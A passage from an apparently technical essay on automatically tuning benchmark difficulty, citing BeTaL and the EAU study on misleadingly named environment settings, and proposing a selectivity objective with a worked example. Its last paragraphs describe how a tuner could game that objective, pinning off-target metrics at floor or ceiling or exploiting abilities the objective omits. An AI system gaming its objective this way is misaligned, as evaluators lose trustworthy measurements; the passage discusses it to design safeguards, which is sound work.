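Numerical errors grew five- to fifteen-fold, while pass rates moved by less than 20 points and in no consistent direction. This fits the prediction but doesn't show that the pass rate is flat. Only about eight tasks at the mildest level count towards the pass rate, so one task changes it by roughly 12 points. The levels also contain different tasks, and some pass-or-fail tasks, such as giving the sign of an effect, depend on the data too.

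### Settings that don't do what their names suggest

An automatic tuner has to rely on what it knows about each setting. BeTaL's prompt for the airline task, for example, lists how each setting should affect difficulty. Records from *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show how such descriptions can mislead. In EAU, a coding agent supervises another agent's training and adjusts the environment during training. In one environment, the agent being trained writes a Python function and has to question a simulated user to find out what the function should do.

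Cai and colleagues write that "an exposed control need not govern every behavior suggested by its name". One setting, *max_reveals*, limited how many different facts the user could give away, but not how often the user could repeat them. Another, *reveal_return_shape*, filtered out facts labelled "shape" (8% of the total), but the leak that Cai and colleagues observed came from facts labelled "return" (18%).

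Other settings had effects that you wouldn't expect from their names. When the coding agent lowered *volunteer_interval* from 10 to 5, one measure of success rose, but the share of turns in which the agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. Cai and colleagues concluded that the rise in success masked a decline in questioning. A tuner that used only the success rate would have counted this as an improvement. With *min_questions*, which requires the agent to ask a minimum number of questions, a counting bug deadlocked 41% of episodes. A benchmark with that bug would seem very hard for reasons unrelated to asking good questions.

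The agent was learning while these training controls changed, so Cai and colleagues present the effects as local observations instead of controlled estimates. Reversing a change gives somewhat better evidence. Cutting the maximum number of steps from 10 to 6 lowered the pass rate by 24.6 points, and restoring the limit raised it by 17.7 points. Several changes to *match_threshold* had no effect larger than the noise of 22.8 points, so its effect is undetermined.

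### Tuning for selectivity

A tuner could search for selective settings if its objective included the off-target metrics. One possible objective, where lower is better, is

J(v) = |T(v) − τ| + λ Σ max(0, |Oⱼ(v) − Oⱼ(v₀)| − mⱼ).

Here v is a proposed combination of settings, v₀ is the easy starting combination, T is the target metric and τ is the score it should reach. Each Oⱼ is an off-target metric with a margin mⱼ, and λ is the weight on the leakage penalty. The first part rewards moving the target metric to τ. The second penalizes any off-target metric that moves further than its margin in either direction.

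In this invented example from the spatial task, the target metric is accuracy on whole sequences, with a target score of 50%. The off-target metric is accuracy on separate single-action problems, with a margin of 2 points. λ is 1.

| Settings | Whole sequences | Single actions | Distance from 50% | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 98% | 40 | 40 |
| More actions | 53% | 97% | 3 | 3 |
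| Larger board that also rotates | 50% | 86% | 0 | 10 |

BeTaL's current rule would select the larger, rotating board because it hits the target exactly. Adding actions ranks higher under the new objective because it leaves each action about as easy as before, though it misses the target by 3 points. The loop could stay much the same, since Dsouza and colleagues let the user define the performance measure, which can combine several measures.

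A tuner would exploit weaknesses in the objective. It could keep an off-target metric flat by choosing settings where that metric is stuck at its floor or ceiling, so the evaluator should rule out such settings beforehand. It could also affect, without penalty, any ability that the objective's sum leaves out.

If the tuner searches separately for target scores of 75%, 50% and 25%, it may produce three unrelated combinations of settings, which wouldn't be levels of one knob. To get a usable knob, the evaluator could let the tuner change only the number of actions and find the value that gives each target score.

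The tuner keeps whichever combination looks best, and with ten problems per trial, some combinations will look selective by luck. The evaluator should therefore use the search only to find candidates, then test the chosen levels on enough fresh problems for an equivalence test.
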